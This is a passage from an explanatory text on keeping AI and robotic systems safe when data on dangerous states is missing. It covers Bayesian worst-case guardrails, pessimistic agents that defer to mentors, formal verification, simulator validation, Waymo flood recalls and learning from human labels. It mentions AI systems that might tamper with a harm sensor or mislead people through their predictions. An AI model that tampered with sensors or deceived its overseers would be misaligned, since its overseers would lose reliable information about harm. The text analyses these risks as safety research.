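Failures that started from the same situation as a success were especially useful. They produced a difference of 0.124 between the average ratings of successful and failed actions, compared with 0.014 for the same number of failures per task collected by letting the robot attempt the tasks.

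The model also got somewhat better at recognizing failures in two groups of tasks for which it had seen no altered demonstrations, but it stayed at chance level in a third. Engineers therefore can't assume that a model trained on cheap failures, such as dropped cups, will recognize expensive ones that nobody has been willing to stage.

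## Planning for the worst model that fits the data

Engineers who cannot collect data on damaging failures can still avoid relying on a single model. Reachability analysis and SageDynX evaluate an action under the worst model that fits the data, but they include only models close to one best estimate. A Bayesian version can also include very different models, each weighted by its probability given the data.

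### Averaging and the worst case

Suppose the drone's engineers give Model B a prior probability of 1% and Model A the other 99%. They are considering the descent from 0.8 m at 2 m/s. Under Model A it ends in a crash with a probability of 0.1%, because a motor might fail. Under Model B the figure is 95%, because a lucky gust might save the drone. Flights above 1 m leave the belief in B at 1%, so the average risk stays at

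0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 95% ≈ 1.05%.

The worst-case risk is 95%. If the engineers accept a risk of up to 2%, a planner that averages the risk over the models that fit the data approves the descent, while one that plans for the worst of those models rejects it.

If 10,000 customers each try the descent once, about 10 drones crash if Model A is true and about 9,500 if Model B is true, so the average of 105 crashes is a very unlikely outcome. But the averaging planner soon finds out which model is right, because a single successful descent cuts the probability of B to about 0.05%. The worst-case planner never gets this evidence.

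### A bound on the true risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses worst-case planning to reject an AI system's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. The paper compares the possible models, or theories, to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the highest risk that any member predicts is never lower than the correct member's prediction.

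Some theories are far less plausible than others, so the guardrail considers only part of the committee. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data. A theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the plausible set.

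If the true theory is on the list and α is less than δ times that theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every moment and for every action. The observations need not be independent, so the system may choose its actions based on earlier results.

The proof works because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Otherwise, the posterior stays above α, so the theory remains in the plausible set and the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk.

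Suppose the drone's engineers want the bound to hold with 95% probability even if the true model had a prior of only 1%. They must set α below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Model B's probability of 1% is above that cut-off, so the guardrail reports a risk of 95% and blocks the descent. If α were 0.02, only Model A would remain and the guardrail would report a risk of 0.1%.

The engineers cannot check the condition on α because they don't know which theory is true. When they choose α, they are choosing how improbable the true theory would have to be for them to ignore it. If Model C is true and they didn't put it on the list, no choice of α makes the bound valid.

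A simpler rule in the same paper multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts and picks the theory with the highest product. If observations are independent draws from one distribution, the chosen theory eventually predicts at least as much harm as the true one. But the proof requires every pair of theories to predict different observations, and Models A and B make the same predictions for flights above 1 m. The rule happens to pick B if B's probability is 1%, but at 0.05% it picks A and allows the descent, no matter how many flights above 1 m follow.

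### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has a known list of ten features, and a hidden list of zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. Every reward also includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The player tends to choose levers with high expected rewards, which are also more likely to exceed the threshold. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting.

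The guardrail rarely rejected a lever when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every lever, which kept both explosions and rewards low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler rule was about as conservative as the guardrail with a low α, although the game violated the rule's assumptions.

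The theorem covers only the very cautious end of this range. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. For levers with a true explosion risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

The game was also easier than the drone's problem. The true hidden list was always among the theories, and it determined the rewards of all ten levers, so pulling a safe lever gave evidence about the dangerous ones, whereas flying above 1 m gives none about the air below.

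Data can also fail to distinguish between theories of what counts as harm. Under one theory, harm might count whenever it occurs, and under another, only when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the plausible set contains both, so a system could avoid tampering with the sensor even once if the theory of actual harm treats tampering as harmful.

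### An honest prediction can still miss the hazard

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same caution to the meaning of a safety rule. It proposes a guardrail that can block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the rule.

The system estimating the risks might itself mislead people to bring about some outcome. To address this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor to match the Bayesian probabilities without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The paper proves that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the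 chance would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small but does not measure them.

This result covers patterns that look like deliberate deception, not honest mistakes caused by missing data. It guarantees safety relative to the Bayesian probabilities, but the paper leaves open whether there is enough data for those probabilities to reflect the real hazards. A perfectly honest predictor that gives Model B a 1% probability would report a 1.05% crash risk for the descent. The proposed guardrail compares this averaged risk with the risk of doing nothing, so it could approve the descent if the threshold were high enough.

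### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter had already designed an agent that plans for the worst plausible model in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They note that earlier planners of this kind needed approximate transition probabilities for every state, so someone had to observe the failures first. Their own agent starts with a countable list of models, which can include every environment a computer program could simulate.

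At each step, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of these models. In the drone example, Model A alone has a probability of 99%, so even with β at 95% the agent would ignore Model B. To include it, β must be at least 99%.

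The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, choose the next action. It samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if the agent's worst-case value is zero, which means that every policy could earn nothing.

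Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a sufficiently simple program can detect, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is a positive number that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause it.

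The proof uses a model that matches the true one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. No observation made before the event can distinguish the two, so their relative probabilities don't change before then. If β is close enough to 1, the altered model stays in the agent's set, and any action that triggers the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or defers to the mentor, because safe data cannot rule out a disaster.

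Designers do not need to describe the disaster or even be able to recognise it. But the guarantee may require a β very close to 1. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.99995%. c is the altered model's prior divided by the true model's, so an event with a less probable altered model requires a β even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, since these observations can greatly raise the probability of the true model.

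The theorem also applies to welcome events. A drone that has never been below 1 m would treat its first landing like its first crash, unless the mentor landed it. The agent is precisely defined, but computing its choices is practical only for very simple lists of models.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying formal proof to AI systems in general. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The world model can be a set of models, in which case the proof can cover the worst of them.

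As with any proof about a model, the guarantee depends on which models the engineers include. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to justify that choice:

- Engineers can write the model by hand where the surroundings are well known or controllable, as they already do for some aircraft controllers.
- If machine learning produces the models, people can check whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
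- Experts can audit the whole model.
- The most ambitious option is to prove that the model is a sound simplification of the basic laws of physics, meaning that it allows for everything those laws permit.

Human behaviour is too complicated for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand. The paper therefore suggests listing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with events as they happen and hand control to a backup system if the two differ. As with Fisac and colleagues' local test, this helps only if the mismatch appears while the backup can still prevent harm.

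Remaining doubt about the model also limits the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Someone still has to justify ε for the states the system will enter.

### Can anyone build the world model?

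One proposed application is a system that decides which DNA sequences are safe to manufacture. Its world model would have to link molecular structure to disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the biological modelling in such proposals would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The paper supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this does not replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

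Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, but the verifier may be unable to prove anything useful if the model includes too much uncertainty. They also argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every route to harm, while a dangerous plan needs only one that works.

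In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple gives another reason for optimism: successful scientific theories tend to be simple, and existing physics already covers the conditions that matter for infrastructure. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists could audit the assumptions with AI assistance. The model would only have to support proofs, for example that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%, and would not have to forecast the weather years ahead.

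However, assuming that physical laws are simple does not rule out Model B for the drone. Model B could be true without any new physics if a powerful extractor fan were pulling air through vents in the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in biology, where even someone with a perfect knowledge of physics could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

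Until recently, Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that pursues this approach. In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI was improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably soon exist anyway.

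The programme's new director, Ammann, sets out its May 2026 plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves the £18 million saved into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann considers it less likely than before that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where much of what needs modelling is software that engineers can inspect. Dalrymple said in the interview that the work on world models was still mostly theory, and that useful tools were expected at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

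As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

### When every action looks dangerous

For any action the drone has never tried, some possible model fits every past flight and predicts a crash. Such models also exist for familiar actions. For example, a model could predict that hovering at 1.5 m is safe for the first 10,000 flights and causes a crash on the next. A planner that keeps all these models will assign every action, including doing nothing, a worst-case crash risk of 100%.

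A cut-off such as α removes the least probable models, but it cannot distinguish far-fetched hazards from real ones. Suppose the engineers add 1,000 invented models about untried actions, each with a prior of 0.001%. With α at 0.0005, the planner keeps Model B and drops all the invented models. To cover a truth as improbable as one of them with 95% confidence, the engineers would have to set α below 0.0000005, and the planner would then keep all 1,000. Flights that avoid the untried actions cannot change how these models rank against Model B, because the ranking comes only from the priors the engineers chose before the first flight.

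Comparing each action with doing nothing helps with models that predict disaster whatever the drone does, because in those models a descent adds no risk. It doesn't help with Model B, which predicts that hovering above 1 m is safe but the descent is not, or with models that predict disaster from only one untried action.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems for their guardrail, because simple theories that classify harmless actions as harmful can fit even a very large data set. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero. For the drone, a pilot would make the first descent below 1 m, and might crash it if Model B is true.

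## Simulators, staged tests and accident records

Before anyone flies the drone below 1 m, its engineers could simulate the descent, crash a cheaper drone on purpose, or find out what happened when other drones got close to the floor. These options don't put the real drone at risk, but each relies on a substitute, and the engineers need a reason to believe that the substitute behaves as the drone would.

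### Where the simulator has been checked

A simulator's *validation domain* is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements. Its *application domain* is the range in which they want to use its predictions. In most engineering design, the validation domain covers the whole application domain. When a simulator is used to predict a space probe's entry into another planet's atmosphere, the application domain lies partly outside the validation domain. For a severe nuclear reactor failure, it may lie entirely outside, because nobody can run closely related experiments.

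Engineers can measure a simulator's accuracy inside the validation domain. If simulated flights above 1 m keep ending within 2 cm of the real ones, engineers can expect roughly the same accuracy from the next prediction there. That figure does not apply below 1 m, where simulators built on Models A and B would disagree despite having identical scores. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) warns that agreement with observations "implies nothing" about scenarios outside their range, and adds that scientists had no agreed way to validate extrapolations. According to NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, there is still no single measure of when a prediction is too far from the data. Engineering teams increasingly ask experts to record that distance and the remaining risk.

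A simulator can also fit the data well because its errors cancel. Suppose the simulated drone is 10% too heavy and its rotors are 10% too strong. In still air, every simulated flight matches the real one. But a downdraught of a given force accelerates the simulated drone about 9% less than the real one, so the simulator underestimates the danger in moving air.

Engineers often add a learned correction to a simulator to bring its output closer to measurements. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), which covers simulators of reactor cooling, warns that such a correction may not apply outside the region covered by its training data, and calls extrapolating it with a Gaussian process "inherently dangerous". The 2014 paper proposes describing each known source of error inside the model, then testing those descriptions against data before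 extrapolating. This helps only with sources of error that somebody has thought of. For the drone, it would mean trusting Newton's laws at 20 cm and treating the force of the air as the uncertain part.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows what can happen when a model is used outside its validation domain. A piece of insulating foam hit the wing during launch, and while the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The foam was hundreds of times larger by volume than the debris used in the tests behind Crater. The program predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because it usually overestimated damage from small pieces. The foam had actually hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. When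 investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a leading-edge panel, it made a hole about 40 cm across.

The investigation called for better models and simulations across NASA, which led the agency to produce a technical handbook. The latest edition, NASA (2026), has sections on the limits of a validated model and on AI models.

### A 5% error at the boundary

A small error in a simulator can produce the wrong answer about safety. Suppose the simulated drone brakes at 3.5 m/s² and the real one at 3.325 m/s², 5% less. If they start braking at a height of 0.8 m while descending at 2 m/s, both stop in time, the simulated drone 23 cm above the floor and the real one 20 cm above it. If they start at 0.6 m, the simulated drone stops 3 cm above the floor, but the real one touches it.

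The simulator misclassifies only about 1% of states with heights up to 1 m and descent speeds up to 2 m/s. Engineers who checked 100 of these states at random would probably find one mistake or none.

A safety filter like that of Fisac and colleagues, if built from this simulator, would still fail every time it had to stop a descent at the last moment, because it acts in the 1% of states where the simulator is wrong. At 2 m/s, the filter would start braking 57 cm above the floor, but the real drone needs 60 cm to stop, so it would hit the floor at about 0.45 m/s.

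If the engineers know that the error is at most 5%, they can fix this by having the filter assume 5% less braking. The accuracy they need also depends on the margin. From 0.8 m, the drone would still stop in time if its real braking were up to 28% weaker than the simulator's, but from 0.6 m the difference would have to be less than 5%.

### Waymo's simulated floods and a real one

In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, a simulator designed to simulate situations beyond those its cars had recorded in nearly 200 million miles of driving. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to generate lidar readings (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the road and its users, or replay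 a recorded drive with different actions. The company showed simulations of a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

If Waymo's cars have never encountered a scene, the company has no recordings to check the simulation against. The simulation's accuracy then depends on how well what the model learned from other people's videos carries over to Waymo's sensors. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

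On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept the car into a creek. Waymo restricted its service that day and decided four days later to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. Another Waymo car had been in a flood-related incident in the same city about two weeks before the accident (Electrek, 2026).

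The recall report describes a car that detected the water and responded badly. It does not mention the simulator, and the space for the cause of the defect is blank, so it does not support the conclusion that the simulator got floods wrong. Waymo may never have tested this situation in simulation, the car may have stopped in simulated floods but not in the real one, or the tests may have revealed the problem and nobody acted on it. The case does show that a company able to simulate flooded streets still had software on the road that could drive into a flood it had detected.

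How realistic a simulated flood has to be depends on what engineers are testing. To test whether the car stops at the water's edge, they only need water that produces realistic sensor readings. To test whether the car could get through, they also need the depth, the current and the force on the car, and a video of a flooded street reveals little about any of these. Real cars also typically struggle to estimate a puddle's depth precisely, according to Glen Chou of Georgia Tech in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026).

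Waymo's first remedy was to limit where its cars could drive, using map changes and weather information to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. The regulator's 11 May letter to the company, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), described the full remedy as still under development.

A restriction like this works only if the company knows in time that the car is about to leave the permitted conditions. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, and several Waymo cars got into difficulty. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports a passenger's account that her car got stuck three times. The third time, other cars were passing through shallower water in the left lane, but the Waymo took the right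 lane. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September after updating its software. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the updates included the ability to detect floodwater. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reported that by October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

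In November, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped on flooded streets and blocked intersections. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If the water was shallow enough to cross, these were false-danger errors, the opposite of the mistake in April. Waymo paused its San Francisco service for a day. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that it paused again on 23 November, with more storms forecast.

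### Tests with something cheaper to break

A staged test uses real physics, so nobody has to write equations for the water or the air, but engineers have to show that the staged situation resembles the real one in the ways that affect the result.

The simplest version uses an expendable copy. The drone's engineers could buy a second drone of the same model and fly it below 1 m. If it lands safely, Model C is almost certainly wrong, and if it crashes, they have lost one cheap drone. They still have to assume that the two drones are alike and that the air will behave the same on the next flight. Owners of a gas turbine or a power grid rarely have a spare to destroy.

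A scale model costs less than a full copy, but it may be impossible to scale everything correctly at once. If shipbuilders tow a model 1/25 as long as the ship, they need one-fifth of the ship's speed to get waves of the right shape, but 25 times the ship's speed to get the right balance between friction and the water's momentum. They therefore match the waves and calculate the friction separately, so a prediction about the full-size ship still depends partly on theory.

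Car safety testers use soft targets, which are foam dummies of cars and pedestrians that give way on impact. They can drive a car with automatic brakes straight at one safely, even if the brakes fail. The dummy has to appear real to both cameras and radar. Even then, a car that brakes for the dummy every time may not brake for a person in unusual clothes, or one who steps out from behind a van.

Sometimes engineers have to test the real machine and approach the danger in steps. Test crews do this when they expand a new aircraft's *flight envelope*, the range of speeds and heights at which it may fly. One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing within seconds. At each speed, the crew shakes the structure and measures its damping, which determines how quickly the vibration dies away. If the damping is 5% at 100 m/s, 4.5% at 110 and 4% at 120,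 a straight line through these values reaches zero at 200 m/s, so 130 m/s looks safe.

Like SafeOpt, this procedure relies on gradual change. But in some designs, damping stays high and then collapses over a narrow range of speeds, so the crew gets little warning. US rules require large airliners to be free of flutter up to 15% above their design dive speed. Test crews do not fly that fast, so manufacturers have to use analysis for the speeds above those tested.

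### Judging a nuclear warhead without exploding it

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. In the following decades, its weapons laboratories still had to report every year on whether ageing warheads would work. The failure here is a warhead that doesn't explode properly, but as with the drone, direct testing is ruled out.

The laboratories use a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. They divide the explosion into stages and identify quantities that must stay above a threshold. For example, a modern warhead starts with a small nuclear explosion, which has to release enough energy to set off the main stage. The margin M is the best estimate of the energy released minus the least energy the main stage needs. U is the combined uncertainty in the two figures. The laboratories want the ratio M/U to be comfortably above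 1.

The real numbers are secret, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the first explosion should release 10 kilotons, give or take 1.2, and the main stage needs 7, give or take 0.9. M is 3. If the two errors are independent, U is √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 and the ratio is 2. If both errors could be at their worst together, U is 2.1 and the ratio is about 1.4, which is still a pass.

If ageing reduces the expected energy to 9 kilotons, M is 2. The ratio is then about 1.3 if the errors are independent and 0.95 if they add up, so whether the warhead passes depends on how the analysts think the errors are related.

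The laboratories estimate U from several kinds of evidence. The simulations have to reproduce the results of past explosive tests. The laboratories also set off the chemical explosives around a substitute metal and X-ray the implosion, and they run experiments on plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Technicians take sample warheads apart to look for signs of ageing.

*Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Models* (Easterling, 2001) came from the nuclear weapons programme at Sandia National Laboratories. It proposes a way to combine evidence from experiments at several levels, from a single physical phenomenon to a whole system. Engineers measure how far the model's predictions are from the experimental results, then use these errors to estimate how uncertain its predictions are for conditions that "cannot or will not be tested". This works only if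 the errors follow a similar pattern in those conditions.

Suppose the drone descends from 0.8 m at 2 m/s, with an estimated downward push of 1.5 m/s² and an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s² based on flights above 1 m. It should stop 23 cm above the floor. An extra push of 0.5 m/s² would use up about 10 cm of that margin, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, is about 2.4. If Model B is true, the drone crashes anyway, because the push near the floor exceeds the estimate by three times the assumed uncertainty.

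Weapons laboratories can't calculate a ratio for a kind of failure that nobody has listed, but they can reduce this risk by keeping refurbished warheads close to designs that worked in past explosive tests.

### Learning from crashes and near misses

Accident records come from real systems that were in danger. They can show what happens inside a dangerous region, such as how deep a current has to be to carry a car away or how injuries depend on the speed of a collision. They are less reliable for predicting how often a new system will enter such a region, because the people in the records made different choices than the new system would.

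Suppose 1,000 streets are flooded. Human drivers watch the cars ahead and mostly avoid deep water, while a robot car cannot judge depth and enters every street.

| Street | Number | Risk of getting stuck | Human drivers enter | Robot car enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 800 | 1% | 720 | 800 |
| Deep | 200 | 60% | 10 | 200 |

About 13 of the 730 human drivers (1.8%) get stuck. The robot car gets stuck 128 times in 1,000 (12.8%), although the water and the vehicles are the same.

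If the records include the depth, engineers can calculate the risk separately for shallow and deep water and correct for the difference. But the figure for deep water comes from only ten drivers. If six of them got stuck, the true risk could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, which puts the robot's overall risk between about 6% and 18%. If human drivers had avoided deep water, the records would contain nothing about it. A database that lists only accidents also leaves out the 717 drivers who got through, so engineers can't calculate a rate from it.

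Near misses are more common than crashes, and they can reveal a false-safe error before anyone is hurt. In late 2025, Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, and the company recalled the software. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The failures came from the same cars and software that engineers wanted to judge, so the engineers did not have to allow for a different driver and only had to assume that a child might have been crossing the road on another day.

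A fix based on logged failures may not prevent many others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* records that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed the software to recognise such zones better and slow down in them. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. The changes evidently did not solve the problem, because in November California banned Waymo's cars from freeways after three had entered closed construction zones in the city of Burlingame. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that the company had filed another recall.

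People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before Columbia's last one, sometimes damaging the tiles. Because all those flights landed safely, managers came to see the foam as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to the crew.

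## Asking people about states the system has not visited

People can recognize dangerous states that are missing from a drone's flight logs. They don't need to break a rotor to know that a drone on the floor with a broken rotor is a bad result. If engineers can show people pictures of such states, a system may be able to learn from their answers to avoid those states without entering them.

### ReQueST: labels on imagined behaviour

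*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called ReQueST. It uses five steps to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a state.

1. Engineers train a world model on recordings of earlier behaviour, ideally safe behaviour by people.
2. A program searches the world model for four kinds of imagined trajectory: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like any that people have already labelled.
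3. A person labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The program retrains the reward model on the labels and returns to step 2, until the person is satisfied with its ratings.
5. The agent plans by trying out actions in the world model and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

The high-reward trajectories expose bad states that the reward model wrongly rates as good. The low-reward trajectories provide examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings. In step 2, the program maximises J(τ) + λ·log p(τ), where J measures how well a trajectory τ fits one of the four kinds and p is its probability under the world model. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic, while λ = 0 lets the program generate almost any trajectory.

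In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent using it never entered one. Agents trained on labels of real trajectories had rarely come near the trap in training and failed 75% of the time.

However, the "person" was a program that knew the correct labels, and Reddy and colleagues had written the rules of movement into the model by hand. Their car-racing test used a learned world model, but the recordings came from random driving. They acknowledge that collecting such data can itself take the system into unsafe states.

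### Real people and a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Contractors spent another 10 hours labelling clips generated by the world model, drawing a curve over each clip to rate it from moment to moment.

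A standard reinforcement learning agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who slipped while exploring. The standard agent collected all three apples, but the ReQueST agent averaged two.

The team also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new labels. The agent was about as safe as before. This is good evidence that a system can learn to avoid a hazard missing from its data, but the hazard was an easy one. Contractors gave the lowest rating as soon as the view came too close to the edge, so the agent could learn to turn back without the world model having to predict a fall.

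Some hazards have no such warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the situation changes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest training on dropped plastic cups and hoping that the training carries over to porcelain. A drone may have a warning zone that people cannot see. Under Model B, a drone at 1.2 m and descending at 2.6 m/s can no longer avoid hitting the floor, yet a picture would show it well clear of the floor.

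The team had hoped to check finished agents inside the world model before releasing them, but its predictions did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena, which they concede would not work for a real-world task.

### Preferences with reasons

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) extend DROPJ, a successor to ReQueST that they had already presented at a conference. The hazard is grass beside the track in a car-racing game. The best ReQueST agent in this game needed about four hours of computing to generate imagined clips. In DROPJ, a person instead drives around inside the world model for five minutes, deliberately leaving the road at times.

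The person then compares pairs of short clips. They say whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one they prefer. The reward model predicts a preference for clip 1 with probability

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total predicted rewards. If both clips are safe and the person prefers clip 1, the training target is 0.75, which a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, matches exactly. If only clip 1 is safe, the target is 1. No finite difference reaches that, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Safety therefore counts for more than speed.

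With 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car touched the grass significantly less often than with preferences alone, though it drove more slowly. When a second person supplied the labels, the car never touched the grass in ten test drives. DROPJ's agent spent no steps on grass while learning because it trained entirely inside the world model, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000.

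That count of zero excludes the recordings used to train the world model, in which people sometimes drove onto the grass on purpose. Kazantzidis and colleagues say that such data should include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. If the danger is a cliff, they would treat states near the edge as unsafe.

The two labellers disagreed on only 6 of the 293 comparisons that both answered and that included an unsafe clip. The method still worked when many of the answers about which of two safe clips was better were wrong, but it stopped working once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

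### A correct label on a false prediction

A planner scores a plan by computing r(s₁) + r(s₂) + …, where r is the reward model and s₁, s₂, … are the states the plan leads to. People's labels can correct r, but the world model predicts the states.

Suppose the drone's engineers train a world model on flights above 1 m, and it predicts that the air below is the same. For the descent from 0.8 m at 2 m/s, it generates a video of the drone slowing down and stopping 23 cm above the floor. A pilot correctly labels the video "safe", since the drone in it never touches the floor. The pilot also correctly labels a video of a crash "unsafe".

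If Model B is true, the commands behind the first video make the real drone hit the floor at about 0.9 m/s. But the planner predicts a safe stop, so it gives it a high score and carries out the commands. More labels would not help, because the existing ones are all correct. Labels also cannot correct the opposite error, where the model predicts a crash that would not happen, because the pilot would rightly label the imagined crash as bad.

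Physically impossible trajectories do no harm if the planner has the right dynamics. In the test with the trap, ReQueST's imagined trajectories jumped from the starting corner to any point in the square, although a real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's side. The agent learned where the trap was from the labels, and the planner used hand-written rules of movement to get around it.

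People can catch some false predictions. DROPJ's labellers could skip clips with obvious glitches, which keeps bad labels out of the reward model but does not correct the world model. The contractors in the 3D arena were told to rate what they saw, treating an apple that vanished and came back as a new apple and giving a neutral rating if the picture became too blurred to follow. A hazard that the world model rendered as a blur would therefore have counted as neutral. The drone video has no visible flaw, because a camera does not show how hard the air is pushing.

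The engineers could instead ask the pilot whether those commands would stop the drone. A pilot who had flown close to the floor might know, and the answer would be evidence about the dynamics. ReQueST and DROPJ have no step that uses this answer, because their labels train only the reward model.

### Asking before an irreversible step

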